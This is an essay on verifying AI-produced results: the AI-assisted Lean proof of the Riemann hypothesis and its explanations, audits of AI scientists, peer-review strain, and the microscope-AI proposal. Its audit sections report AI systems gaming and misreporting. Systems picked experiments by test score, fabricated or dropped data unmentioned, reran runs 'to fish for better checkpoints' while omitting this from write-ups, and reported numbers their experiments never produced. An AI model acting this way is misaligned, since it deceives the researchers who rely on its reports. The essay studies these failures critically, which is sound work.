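The first attempts to make the Lean proof smaller mostly failed. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, describes a volunteer project called rh-trim, which looked for code that the final theorems never used. Deleting all of it would have removed at most about 8% of the proof, and the trimmed version never compiled. The project did find that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the proof. The rest builds the tools that argument needs, including well-established theories that nobody had yet added to Lean's library. A human author could have cited many of those theories from books and papers, so there is much less new mathematics to learn than the proof's 17 million lines suggest.

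On 25 November, five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted *grh-lean*, a rewritten proof they had made with Claude. It has a readable edition of about 300,000 lines of code, with a reading guide and extensive notes, and a compact edition of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, but Jay reports that an ordinary computer with 24 gigabytes of memory can compile the new version in an hour or two. The new version also passed when Michael Rubinstein and Andrew Sutherland repeated the Lean checks on it.

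Making a proof shorter is different from making it clearer. The readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one because it includes more help for readers. It is also unclear how many pages the compact edition would fill as a paper. Jay estimates fewer than 1,300 by scaling down the joke figure of 250,000, but scaling down the later figure of about 60,000 would give roughly 300. Neither estimate is very reliable, since a line of compressed code probably takes more words to explain than a line of padded code.

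The rewriting still helped people who wanted to understand the proof. They could search and compile the result on their own computers, and later explanations drew on it. But anyone who read all 76,000 lines would have to work out which ideas mattered.

### Explaining it

Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, directed the work on his guide, and Claude, Codex and Gemini wrote it. The guide covers only the Riemann zeta function, while the Lean proof also handles a larger family of functions. Rubinstein aimed for the style of classical number theory, worked out the simplest case of the construction in full, and listed the published theorems that the Lean code relies on. In the version of 22 November, the central estimate still depended on the thirteen unproved hypotheses mentioned earlier. Later in November he added a 45-page outline of Sernau's shorter proof.

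Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University took a similar approach, directing Claude as it drafted a 73-page account. McBurnett notes that the account states exactly which steps it takes on trust. Readers have to rely on the Lean code for those steps, but the gaps don't cast doubt on the theorem, because Lean has checked the whole argument.

Bartosz Naskręcki's interactive atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, links each component of the argument to the relevant Lean code. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) draws every file as a rectangle and colours it by branch of mathematics. A program assigned the branches, and its labels match a language model's classification of the same files only about half the time. A picture like this can help readers navigate the code, but it can't explain why the theorem is true.

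The atlas does explain part of the proof. It starts from a sum over prime powers:

G(*y*) = Σ Λ(*n*)(*y*/*n* − 1) − *y* log *y* + (1 + γ)*y*, where *n* runs over the whole numbers up to *y*

Here Λ(*n*) is log *p* if *n* is a power of a prime *p*, and 0 otherwise, and γ is about 0.577. The sum is a weighted count of primes and their powers, and the remaining terms subtract the expected total. G(*y*) therefore measures how far the primes deviate from their expected distribution.

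Each zero of the zeta function adds a wave to G whose height grows like *y*^β, where β is the real part of the zero. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, β is always 1/2 for these zeros, which would keep G to about the size of √*y*. A zero with a larger β would add a wave that eventually rose far above that level.

The proof uses an upper bound to rule out such a wave. For any small positive number ε, Alpöge and Claude build a combination of sums like G that stays below *x*^(1/2 + 9ε) at every point *x* between some large number *Y* and *Y*^(3/2), and they can make *Y* as large as they like. The weights in the combination are positive, which stops the waves from a given zero from cancelling out. If a zero had β greater than 1/2, its wave would exceed the bound somewhere in one of these stretches. So no zeros lie to the right of the line where β is 1/2. A symmetry of the zeta function pairs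 every zero on the left of the line with one on the right, so there are none on the left either.

Someone who follows this can say what would change the result. For example, a higher upper bound of *x*^0.6 would exclude only zeros with β above 0.6. An upper bound is enough without a matching lower bound because a wave that falls must also rise. This part of the argument is understandable, and people had a readable version within days.

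The hard part is showing that the ceiling holds. Alpöge traces the idea to Sergei Stepanov, who in the 1960s found an elementary way to prove a version of the Riemann hypothesis for equations over finite number systems. Stepanov built a polynomial that has a zero, repeated many times, at every solution of the equation. A polynomial can have only a limited number of zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution accounts for many of them, there can't be too many solutions.

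Mathematicians normally check for repeated zeros by differentiating, but nobody knows how to differentiate whole numbers in the same way. The new proof uses theta lifts to imitate the repeats. These operations turn one highly symmetrical function into another with a different kind of symmetry. For a sum over numbers up to *x*, Claude proposed a chain of about √*x* theta lifts. Alpöge expected this detail to astonish other mathematicians.

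This tells readers where the idea came from, but not why the chain produces a ceiling of the right height. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation that builds on work by Sernau and Rubinstein. It simplifies the step from the estimate to the hypothesis by checking a weighted sum over certain primes only at fourth powers of whole numbers, and it combines what remains into a single, neater estimate. It does not prove the arithmetic bound that this estimate depends on. When Holtz posted it on 2 December, twelve days after the release, people could explain in several ways why the estimate implies the Riemann hypothesis, but they still had to rely on Lean for much of the estimate itself.

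A day earlier, hundreds of mathematicians had crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne discuss the proof, as Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years, according to Torres's summary of his views.

People may be able to use the method before they understand it. According to McBurnett, Axiom Math extended it within ten days of the release to families of number fields, which are enlarged versions of the ordinary fractions. The extension still depends on three published theorems. Using a result on a new case is normally good evidence that somebody understands it, but the evidence is weaker when AI systems can do much of the adapting.

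### A machine-made result that people caught up with

Mathematicians understood an earlier AI-assisted result about the same zeros much faster. In August 2026, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, using Claude, proved that slightly more than two thirds of the zeta function's zeros lie on the critical line, where all of them lie if the Riemann hypothesis is true. The previous record was slightly more than 5/12. Alpöge and Furman also showed that these zeros are simple, meaning that none is repeated.

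By September the number theorist Youness Lamzouri had posted a new proof. In October a preprint by Knausgård, *More than 83.9% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function are distinct*, improved the proportion to 67.35%. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) lists it alongside Lamzouri's. In November Ye (2026), in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, derived essentially the original result again from two older papers, one by Enrico Bombieri and one by M. Ram Murty and Alexandru Zaharescu. Ye asks whether somebody could have combined their methods 26 years before Claude did.

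Ye's proof makes the theorem easier to understand, though no more certain, by connecting it with methods that specialists already knew. This is close to what Tao means by canonicalisation, although the result is still far from a textbook treatment. The proof also changes what specialists can learn from the AI system's success, because if the ingredients were available in 2000, the field had overlooked a combination of known ideas and may have overlooked others.

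Ye identifies two key ingredients in the August proof that number theorists could study separately. The Riemann proof would take much more work to explain. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, so only a few people could follow all of it even if Claude had written it beautifully. Mathematicians have also had only two weeks to study it, compared with about three months for the earlier result, so it is too early to say that it resists explanation.

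The August result also shows how quickly this kind of work can be overtaken. Once the Riemann hypothesis was proved, nobody needed a separate argument that two thirds of the zeros lie on the line. That theorem was superseded after about three months, though the new proofs are still worth having for their methods.

### Giving credit for explanations

Mathematicians have usually given less credit for explaining a theorem than for proving it first. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026), a guest post on Tao's blog, proposes that they give new "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit they have given new proofs. A motivated explanation's main purpose is to answer the question "how would you think of that?", and it may be readable only by experts. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, acknowledges that the proposal could look self-serving, but he is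 not asking universities to reward popularisation.

A motivated explanation can introduce a new object only after the reader has seen the problem it solves, whereas a proof can begin with a strange definition and show later that it works. Unlike a proof, in which every statement must be correct, an explanation can also start with a natural but wrong idea, show where it fails, and repair it. The physicist Michael Nielsen calls such stories "discovery fiction" because they describe how somebody could have found an idea, not necessarily how anyone did.

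This makes the proposal well suited to machine-made proofs. A writer can give a good account of how a person might have arrived at a chain of √*x* theta lifts without knowing what happened inside Claude. The explanation would succeed if readers could see why somebody would try such a chain, and why a much shorter one would fail. By this standard, Naskręcki's account of the waves and the ceiling is nearly a motivated explanation. The guides to the estimate do not yet meet the standard, because they mainly describe the steps.

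Sanderson admits that nobody will ever build a proof checker like Lean for motivated explanations. He thinks reviewers could still judge an explanation fairly reliably by asking whether it is clear where each new idea came from. That seems workable, but a persuasive story can make readers feel that they could have discovered an idea when they couldn't have. Reviewers could guard against this by asking readers to apply the idea to a slightly different problem.

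The current rewards discourage this work. Timothy Gowers spent about half his working time for roughly five years editing *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, whose survey articles are among Sanderson's best examples. Gowers has said that winning the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, made him freer to take on such a project. A young mathematician looking for a permanent job could hardly spend that much time on one.

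Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT expect proofs to earn mathematicians much less credit. In their essay *Mathematics of the Future*, which McBurnett quotes, they compare mathematics to a city that uses gold as money until strangers arrive who can make gold from other metals. They want teaching, synthesis and exposition to bring recognition instead. They also imagine AI agents distilling a vast library of machine-found mathematics into a form that suits people, which mathematicians would interpret. Etingof has been a part-time consultant for Anthropic since July, though he says he held his views before then.

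AI systems already do some of this work. They drafted both long guides to the Riemann proof and helped shorten the code. They seem to be best at explaining mathematics that people already understand well. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026), an interactive introduction that Dunn had Claude Fable 5.2 build, leads a reader with no background from a simple sum to the prime numbers in two short chapters. Teachers have been refining that explanation since Euler's time, but nobody has yet refined one for the new estimate. An AI system therefore has no good model to follow when explaining the estimate, and most readers couldn't tell whether its explanation was right.

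## The work of checking AI findings in the experimental sciences

Mathematicians who can't explain the Riemann proof can still be sure it is correct, because Lean has checked every line. Biologists, chemists and social scientists have no program that can check an AI system's findings this way. They have to work out both whether a finding is true and why, and they usually need some understanding of the subject to do either.

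### Why experiments have no proof checker

Unlike a formal proof, a biology paper doesn't contain everything someone needs to check it. Suppose an AI system analyses an experiment and reports that a drug slows the growth of tumours. A program can rerun the statistics and confirm that the data give the number in the report. But nobody can tell from the data file whether a technician swapped two cages or the scanner drifted out of calibration halfway through. To rule out such mistakes, somebody has to know how experiments of this kind go wrong, and may have to inspect the equipment or repeat the experiment.

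Even when the data are sound, the result depends on how people analyse them. In a 2018 study, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams of researchers the same data and asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The teams had made different choices, many of them defensible, such as which other facts about the players to adjust for. An AI agent can try dozens of such analyses in an afternoon and report only one.

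Instruments add another layer of inference. Chemists who say they have made a new compound have usually identified it from an indirect measurement, such as the pattern of X-rays that scatter off a powder, and more than one substance may fit the pattern.

The best check is replication, in which other people repeat the work with their own samples and equipment. It often costs about as much as the original experiment. AI has made it much easier to produce and write up a claim, but replication can still require growing cells, which takes as long as before.

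### A simple model of the backlog

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI system makes 1,000 claims a month and 80% of them are right. Reviewers have time to check 200, which they pick at random. The backlog grows by 800 claims a month, of which about 160 are wrong. After a year it contains 9,600 claims, including about 1,920 wrong ones that nobody has identified.

These errors matter more when scientists build on the claims. If a conclusion depends on ten unchecked claims, each with an independent 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The conclusion might still be true if some of the claims are wrong, but it would have less support than it appears to have. For a better than even chance that all ten are right, the system would have to be right more than 93% of the time.

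If a system makes *N* claims a month, a share *p* of them are right, and reviewers check *R* at random, then on average (*N* − *R*)(1 − *p*) wrong claims go unchecked each month.

| Illustration | Claims a month | Share right | Full checks | Wrong claims left unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1,000 | 80% | 200 | 160 |
| Twice the reviewing time | 1,000 | 80% | 400 | 120 |
| Half the error rate | 1,000 | 90% | 200 | 80 |
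| Half the error rate, twice the output | 2,000 | 90% | 200 | 180 |
| Starting case, with reviewers who first screen for plausibility | 1,000 | 80% | 150 | 100 |

A more accurate AI system can leave more errors in the literature if it also works faster. For example, a system with half the error rate that works twice as fast could leave 180 wrong claims unchecked each month instead of 160.

The model treats all claims as equally important, which exaggerates the problem. Most findings have little influence, so reviewers can concentrate on the ones others want to use. The model also assumes that errors are independent, but a system that misreads an instrument may make the same mistake in all ten claims. The chance that all ten are right is then higher than 11%, but the claims can also be consistent with one another and all be wrong.

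### How understanding makes checking cheaper

The last row of the table assumes that reviewers understand the subject well enough to judge quickly whether a claim is plausible. If this takes a twentieth of the time of a full check, screening all 1,000 claims takes as long as 50 full checks and leaves time for 150. If reviewers flag half of the 200 wrong claims, along with 50 correct ones, they can fully check every flagged claim and find 100 errors instead of 40. About 88% of the 850 unflagged claims are right, and a conclusion that depends on ten of them is fully supported about 29% of the time.

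Reviewers can't use this shortcut when nobody understands how a result could come about. They have to check every claim in full, so a loss of understanding makes the backlog grow faster.

Kosmos, from the company Edison Scientific, is an AI scientist, a system that carries out much or all of a research project with little human direction. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system analysed chemical measurements from the brains of mice to find out why cooling protects the brain from injury. Kosmos concluded that cooled brains recycle nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, which takes less energy than making them from scratch. This closely matched an analysis that people had done but not yet published.

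Kosmos then tried to rule out that the brains were also making new nucleotides. It looked for a correlation between the amounts of finished nucleotides and the amounts of raw materials for new ones, and found no strong relationship. But the data recorded only how much of each substance was present at one moment. As Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge, such data can't establish how active a chemical pathway is, much as the water level in a bath doesn't reveal how fast water is running in and out. Someone who knows this can reject the step after reading a sentence or two, while other readers could rerun all the code and find nothing wrong.

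Screening findings for plausibility can also reject true results. In the 1980s many doctors dismissed Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's evidence that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, partly because they thought bacteria couldn't survive in stomach acid. It is therefore safer to use plausibility to choose which findings to check than to judge whether they are true.

### The A-Lab and GNoME disputes

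Materials scientists had an early public argument about checking AI findings. In November 2023 a team led by Gerbrand Ceder at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, had made more than 40 new compounds in 17 days. Robots mixed and heated powders, and software compared the X-ray pattern of each product with the pattern expected from the target compound.

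Within months, a group of chemists that included Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave had checked the products one by one and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. In their view, about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably already known compounds. The predicted structures gave each element its own fixed positions in the crystal, but atoms of similar metals often share positions at random, which makes a different and usually more symmetrical crystal.

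Ordered and disordered crystals can produce similar X-ray patterns, but the pattern of an ordered crystal often has extra, weaker peaks. To find the problem, the critics had to know which metals swap places easily and which peaks would appear if they hadn't swapped. They also had to recognise when a proposed structure fitted a pattern poorly, and know the older literature on disordered compounds. The published data were enough for people who understood them, so the critics did not need to repeat any of the syntheses. Ceder accepted that a human expert could analyse the patterns better, but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do.

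Google DeepMind announced its own materials results on the same day. A neural network called GNoME had helped predict 2.2 million new crystal structures, and DeepMind listed about 380,000 of them as the most stable. "Stable" here means that, according to a calculation, the crystal would not lower its energy by turning into a combination of other known materials. DeepMind noted that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures, which is good evidence that at least some of the predictions were accurate.

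Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, two materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, looked through the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were minor variations on known materials, and thousands contained radioactive elements so scarce that hardly anybody could use the compounds. Their criticism was mostly about value, since even an accurate prediction can be useless. They could judge this without running calculations or experiments because they knew what chemists do with materials. But two people can't read 380,000 entries, and they accepted that the list might contain some important compounds they hadn't found.

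### What audits of AI scientists have found

The developers of Kosmos chose three reports they considered representative and asked expert scientists to test 102 statements from them. The scientists checked each statement with their own analysis or by searching the literature, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. They judged 79.4% of the statements accurate, close to the 80% in the model above.

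Accuracy depended heavily on the type of statement. The scientists could reproduce 85.5% of the statements based on data analysis and confirm 82.1% of those based on the literature, but only 57.9% of the statements that combined the two into an interpretation were accurate. That last figure represents 11 of 19 interpretations, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The pattern is still worrying because interpretations are claims about what a finding means, and they are the part of a report that other scientists are most likely to repeat. If the true rate is 57.9%, three independent interpretations would all be accurate only about 19% of the time.

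Mitchener and colleagues also estimated how long a person would need to do what Kosmos does in a run of up to 12 hours. In an average run, Kosmos performs 166 data analyses and reads 1,500 papers. At two hours per analysis and 15 minutes per paper, a person would need roughly 700 hours, or about four months of full-time work. The developers present this as time saved, but a sceptic would need roughly as long to repeat everything. Kosmos links every statement to its source, though, so a reader can check one claim without redoing the whole run.

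The AI Scientist, from the company Sakana AI, is the best-known system of this kind. It does machine-learning research on computers. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) reports that one of the system's manuscripts passed the first round of peer review at a conference workshop. The workshop accepts 70% of submissions, so this result shows little more than that the system can write an acceptable paper.

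Some flaws don't appear in the finished paper. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested a later version of The AI Scientist and a second system, Agent Laboratory. They invented a task that the systems could not have seen in training, in which a program must learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes. To check whether the systems cheated by looking at the test answers while training the program, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of those answers at random. No method could reliably predict the flipped answers, so a test score well above 80% or 70%, respectively, would have revealed cheating. Neither system cheated in this way.

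However, both systems could see how each of their experiments had scored on the final test, and they favoured those that scored well, even when other results suggested that the method was weak. Both also sometimes created artificial data or used only part of the data they were given, without mentioning it in the paper. Readers would have trouble noticing, because the paper reports a real result and leaves out the other attempts.

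*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), a summary of work at the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a test in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a better way to train a language model. The researchers compared the results with a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen. The better attempt achieved 15% of that paper's improvement, after an adjustment for speed.

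When the models made little progress, they reran almost identical experiments until one looked good by chance. If a useless method has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement in a single run, it has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of doing so at least once in 20 runs. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up omitted its reruns. The researchers had to check every result themselves, which used up much of the time that automation was supposed to save.

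In another study, AI agents sometimes reported numbers that their experiments had not produced. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had three AI agents write 117 computer science papers, at about $9 each. Two of the researchers examined every paper alongside its code and output files. The reported results did not match the files in 5% of the papers by OpenAI's Codex, 31% of those by Anthropic's Claude Code and 77% of those by Kimi Code, from the Chinese company Moonshot. None of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference. Stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, and the differences between the three agents suggest that one system's error rate is little help in predicting another's.

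Errors can also come from misunderstanding an experiment. Epoch AI has tested models on its own everyday work, which is closer to data analysis than to laboratory science. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot study in which GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about what the models could do. Someone who only checks that the 22% figure is correct would have trouble catching this mistake, which is easy to spot for a person who knows that a model can reach its output limit before it answers.

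Epoch AI repeated the exercise with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. In October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, had met 65% of that standard on average. In research tasks the newer models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. A scientist who understands a result knows which part is surprising and which needs a second look. If the AI system doesn't provide this judgement, the person checking its report has to provide it.

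Some AI work now needs less checking. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. But even when a system does most of a research task well, someone still has to find the part it did badly.

### When good writing stops being a signal

Reviewers have never had time to check everything, so they have relied on clues. One was the quality of the writing, because authors who could describe a complicated finding precisely had usually thought about it carefully.

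Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, found that AI has undermined this clue. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. A program estimated whether each abstract written after ChatGPT's release had been through a language model by comparing its word choice with that of human-written and AI-rewritten abstracts. The researchers measured the writing's complexity by the length of its sentences and words, and used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as a rough sign of quality.

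More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers written without AI, but a lower chance among papers written with it. The researchers found the same reversal in referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference. A reviewer who still treats complex writing as a good sign will therefore tend to overrate weak papers that AI helped to write.

Scientists posted more papers after they started using language models. Compared with similar scientists who did not use them, their output rose by 36% on arXiv (mathematics, physics, computing and other subjects), 53% on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% on SSRN (social sciences). Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim that AI use caused the increase. Scientists may start using AI when they are about to write more anyway, and the program can detect AI use only in posted papers. The data also end before AI agents could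 carry out research, so they mostly reflect help with writing.

More recent figures show editors and reviewers under pressure. *The Pressure Point* (Hansen, 2026) reports that journals using ScholarOne, Silverchair's software for managing submissions, received 3.86 million submissions in 2025, up 7% on the year before. Submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were 33% higher than in the same quarter of 2025. For every paper they accept, editors now reject 2.49 without sending them to referees, compared with 1.69 in 2022. Silverchair takes this as a sign that the growth is not a scientific renaissance. Overloaded editors may also have become stricter, in which case some good papers are losing their chance of a proper review.

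A conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received nearly 29,000 papers for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, reports that the organisers tripled the committee that oversees reviewing, to 28,000 people, so the number of papers per member fell by about a third. Organisers of a large AI conference can evidently find more reviewers, but it is harder to triple the number of people who know a subject well enough to spot an implausible result. Early-career researchers already do much of the reviewing, usually without pay.

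arXiv, the largest preprint server, has responded by limiting how many papers one person can submit, as Jones (2026), in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?*, reports. A cap reduces the number of claims people have to check, but it applies equally to a careless author and to one who has used AI well.

The surge is larger in some fields than in others. *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) estimates that between a quarter and a half of economics working papers showed signs of AI writing by the summer of 2026. The number of working papers is growing substantially, but submissions to journals and conferences have risen less sharply. Economists seem to have adopted AI faster than they have increased their output. This fits a field where collecting good data can take years, although AI agents may shorten that work too.

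### Can AI do the checking?

If AI systems can produce claims faster than people can check them, an obvious remedy is to have AI check them too. How well this works seems to depend mainly on what information the automated reviewer can access.

Zhang and colleagues tested the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which reads a manuscript and gives it a score out of 10. On 200 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, human reviewers scored accepted papers an average of 1.52 points higher than rejected ones, while the automated reviewer scored them 0.25 points higher. Judging by the text of its reviews, it would have accepted 76% of the papers the conference accepted and 52% of those it rejected. Human decisions are also inconsistent. When another conference, NeurIPS, sent the same papers to two committees in 2021, the committees disagreed on about 23% of them. But this inconsistency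 is unlikely to explain why the automated reviewer separated accepted from rejected papers so poorly.

The automated reviewer gave the Claude Code papers an average of 5.45, about the same as a typical human submission. The three agents that had written the papers then reviewed all of them, this time with access to the code and output files. Average scores fell by 0.85 for the Claude Code papers, 0.42 for Codex and 0.86 for Kimi Code. The reviewers also changed between rounds, so the extra evidence may not account for the whole drop.

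In a cleaner comparison, Luo and colleagues had a language model look for the hidden flaws described above. When it saw only the finished paper, it answered a yes-or-no question correctly 51% of the time, about the same as chance. When it also saw the code and the logs of what the system had done, it was right 74% of the time. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require authors to submit these records with any research an AI system carried out on its own. This would be an easy way to help automated reviewers, but few human referees will read tens of thousands of lines of code.

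An auditor can be nearly perfect at finding one kind of error and poor at finding another. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes that researchers publish their work as structured files that AI agents can inspect, with explicit links between claims and evidence. The paper tests an automated auditor for these files by planting five kinds of error in each of 23 research projects. The auditor found every claim that cited a non-existent experiment and every claim that went further than its evidence, but only 22% of the "orphan" experiments, which no claim refers to. This gap is serious because an orphan experiment may be one that didn't turn out as the author hoped. Planted errors are also probably easier to find than real ones, because someone has already thought of them.

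Better design can prevent some errors before anyone has to review them. *AutoResearch* (2026) reports that its research system had 5 recorded problems in an evaluation where rival systems had between 11 and 27. The comparison comes from the system's own developers, but it suggests that error rates depend partly on how people build a system around a model.

A harder problem is that the author and the reviewer may share blind spots. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of errors. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% of errors get past both. If they miss the same errors, 20% get through, and the second review adds confidence without catching anything new. Reviewers built on the same language model, or on models trained on similar text, are probably somewhere in between. People share blind spots too, especially when they trained in the same field, but AI reviewers may share more of them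 because their models come from a handful of companies.

The A-Lab had this problem because its predictions assumed that every element had its own place in the crystal, and the software that judged its products compared them with structures mostly based on the same assumption. The software could confirm that a pattern roughly fitted an ordered crystal, but it was poorly suited to detecting that a disordered one fitted better. In Hong's tests, the models favoured their own output over better human work, which points to another kind of bias. However, once Zhang and colleagues' agents could compare the text of papers with the files, they did mark down papers written by similar agents. Better evidence can therefore make up for some of a reviewer's bias.

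People may be able to hand over questions of method to AI sooner than questions of importance. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to choose better questions. A system that can design a good study can probably recognise a badly designed one. *The Last Human-Written Paper* likewise leaves human reviewers to judge whether a finding is new and significant.

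Reviewers can reduce shared blind spots by using models from different companies, much as mathematicians recheck a formal proof with programs written by different people. But all of these models would process the same files, so none could detect that the original laboratory had used a contaminated sample. Another laboratory with its own samples and instruments might detect it, although this is usually the slowest and most expensive check.

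## Microscope AI, the proposal to learn from a model without deploying it

Reviewers and replications examine what an AI system reports, but people can also look inside the system for what it has learned. Interpretability research explains what a neural network computes by examining its internal workings, and researchers mostly use it to make AI systems safer. Microscope AI is a proposal to use it to learn about the world. People would train a model, study what it has learned, and act on that knowledge themselves instead of deploying the model as an agent.

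### Where the idea came from

The proposal is usually credited to Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher who led a team at OpenAI at the time. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety, described it in a 2019 post, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (AGI means artificial general intelligence). Hubinger warned that the post was his own interpretation, but Olah called it "pretty accurate" in the comments. Olah added that the idea owed a lot to Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen, and that Nick Cammarata had coined the name.

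Olah had noticed that safety researchers worried about agents, meaning systems that choose actions to reach a goal, yet seemed to accept that somebody had to build them. He thought people could use machine learning as a microscope instead, and gave Google Translate as an example. People normally type in a sentence and take the translation. To use the same network as a microscope, they would need an interface to all the knowledge about languages implicit in it. They would benefit from studying that knowledge directly, and might never need a translation.

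Hubinger turned this into a procedure in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers train a model to predict data from a domain they want to understand. During training, they use interpretability tools to verify that the model only predicts and does not search for ways to achieve a goal. They then use the same tools to find out what the model has learned about the data, and use that knowledge to guide their own decisions instead of letting the model act.

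For a scientist, most of the work comes after training. Suppose doctors train a model to predict who will develop a disease. They would look inside it for concepts, such as a quantity that tracks inflammation, and for relations between them, such as whether raising that quantity raises the predicted risk. They would then have to test these ideas on patients or in a laboratory, because a model can predict well from patterns that don't cause the disease, as the disease-predicting network that Emily Sullivan discusses partly did. Hubinger does not list this testing as a separate step, but without it the doctors could only guess whether what they found in the model is true of the disease.

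### Two benefits that can come apart

Microscope AI is meant to give people the knowledge that a model has learned. A biologist who uses AlphaFold gets a prediction of a protein's shape but no explanation for it. If the biologist could read from the network which features of the sequence determine the shape, and how, they could explain the prediction and say what would change it.

Another promised benefit of microscope AI is that no system chooses its outputs for their effects on the world. Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, considered this the important safety feature in a comment on Hubinger's post. A model that does not consider the consequences of its outputs can't use them to manipulate or deceive anyone. People who study a model of the weather don't have to wonder whether it is trying to influence them, as they would if they took advice from a capable agent.

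Microscope AI can provide safety without adding to human knowledge. In the 2019 version of the proposal, people could use the insights either with a human in the loop or "in some automated way". If a program extracted the insights and passed them straight to another program, nobody would learn anything. The proposal helps with the loss of human understanding only if people read the insights themselves.

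### Krenn's computational microscope

Scientists also use the word "microscope" for something broader. Mario Krenn, one of the physicists behind the gravitational-wave detector search, and his colleagues described three roles for AI in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022). As a computational microscope, a computer reveals what instruments can't, for example by simulating how the atoms in a virus protein move. As a source of inspiration, AI produces surprising ideas or solutions that people then work to understand, as the physicists did with the detectors. As an agent of understanding, AI would grasp something new and explain it to people, which the group thought no system had yet done.

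A simulation of a virus counts as a computational microscope even if physicists wrote all its rules and it contains no trained model. Olah's proposal always starts from a trained model, and people learn by studying its internals. Despite the similar name, the proposal is closer to what Krenn's group calls a source of inspiration, which includes finding new concepts by inspecting models.

### How to read a small network

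Suppose a network predicts the height of high tide at a harbour from the date, the air pressure and past heights. Nobody has told it about the Moon. Two of its neurons, the small units that each compute one number, both have the value 2.1 on a particular day. This value is called the neuron's activation. (All the activations and heights here are invented.)

Researchers begin by recording activations over thousands of days. They are looking for features, which are the concepts or quantities that the network keeps track of. A feature often corresponds to a direction, meaning a fixed mixture of activations that rise and fall together. Say that this network has three:

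| Feature | Effect on the two neurons | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Peaks every 14.8 days | Raises only the first | (1, 0) |
| Rises in storms | Raises only the second | (0, 1) |
| Peaks every 27.6 days | Raises both equally | (0.7, 0.7) |

Neither neuron is easy to interpret alone, because each responds to two different things. Researchers can separate the features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as strengths for a longer list of features and then rebuilds the activations from those strengths. They train it to make this quantity small:

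|*x* − *x̂*|² + λ Σ *fᵢ*

Here *x* is the original set of activations, *x̂* is the rebuilt set, *fᵢ* is the strength of feature *i*, which can't be negative, and λ controls how strongly training discourages the use of features. The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards short explanations. The activations (2.1, 2.1) could come from a strength of 2.1 for both the 14.8-day feature and storms, a total of 4.2, or from a strength of 3 for the 27.6-day feature alone. Training favors the second explanation because its total is lower. If a storm did arrive at the peak of the 14.8-day cycle, the autoencoder would activate the wrong feature.

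The features are unlabeled, so to identify them somebody has to notice that the Moon lines up with the Sun every 14.8 days and comes closest to the Earth every 27.6 days. A person who knew only about the first cycle would then have reason to suspect that the Moon's distance matters too, which is the kind of discovery microscope AI is meant to produce.

Researchers next trace the circuit, the set of connected features that computes a result. They might find that an earlier layer tracks the days since the last peak and activates the 27.6-day feature, which raises the predicted tide.

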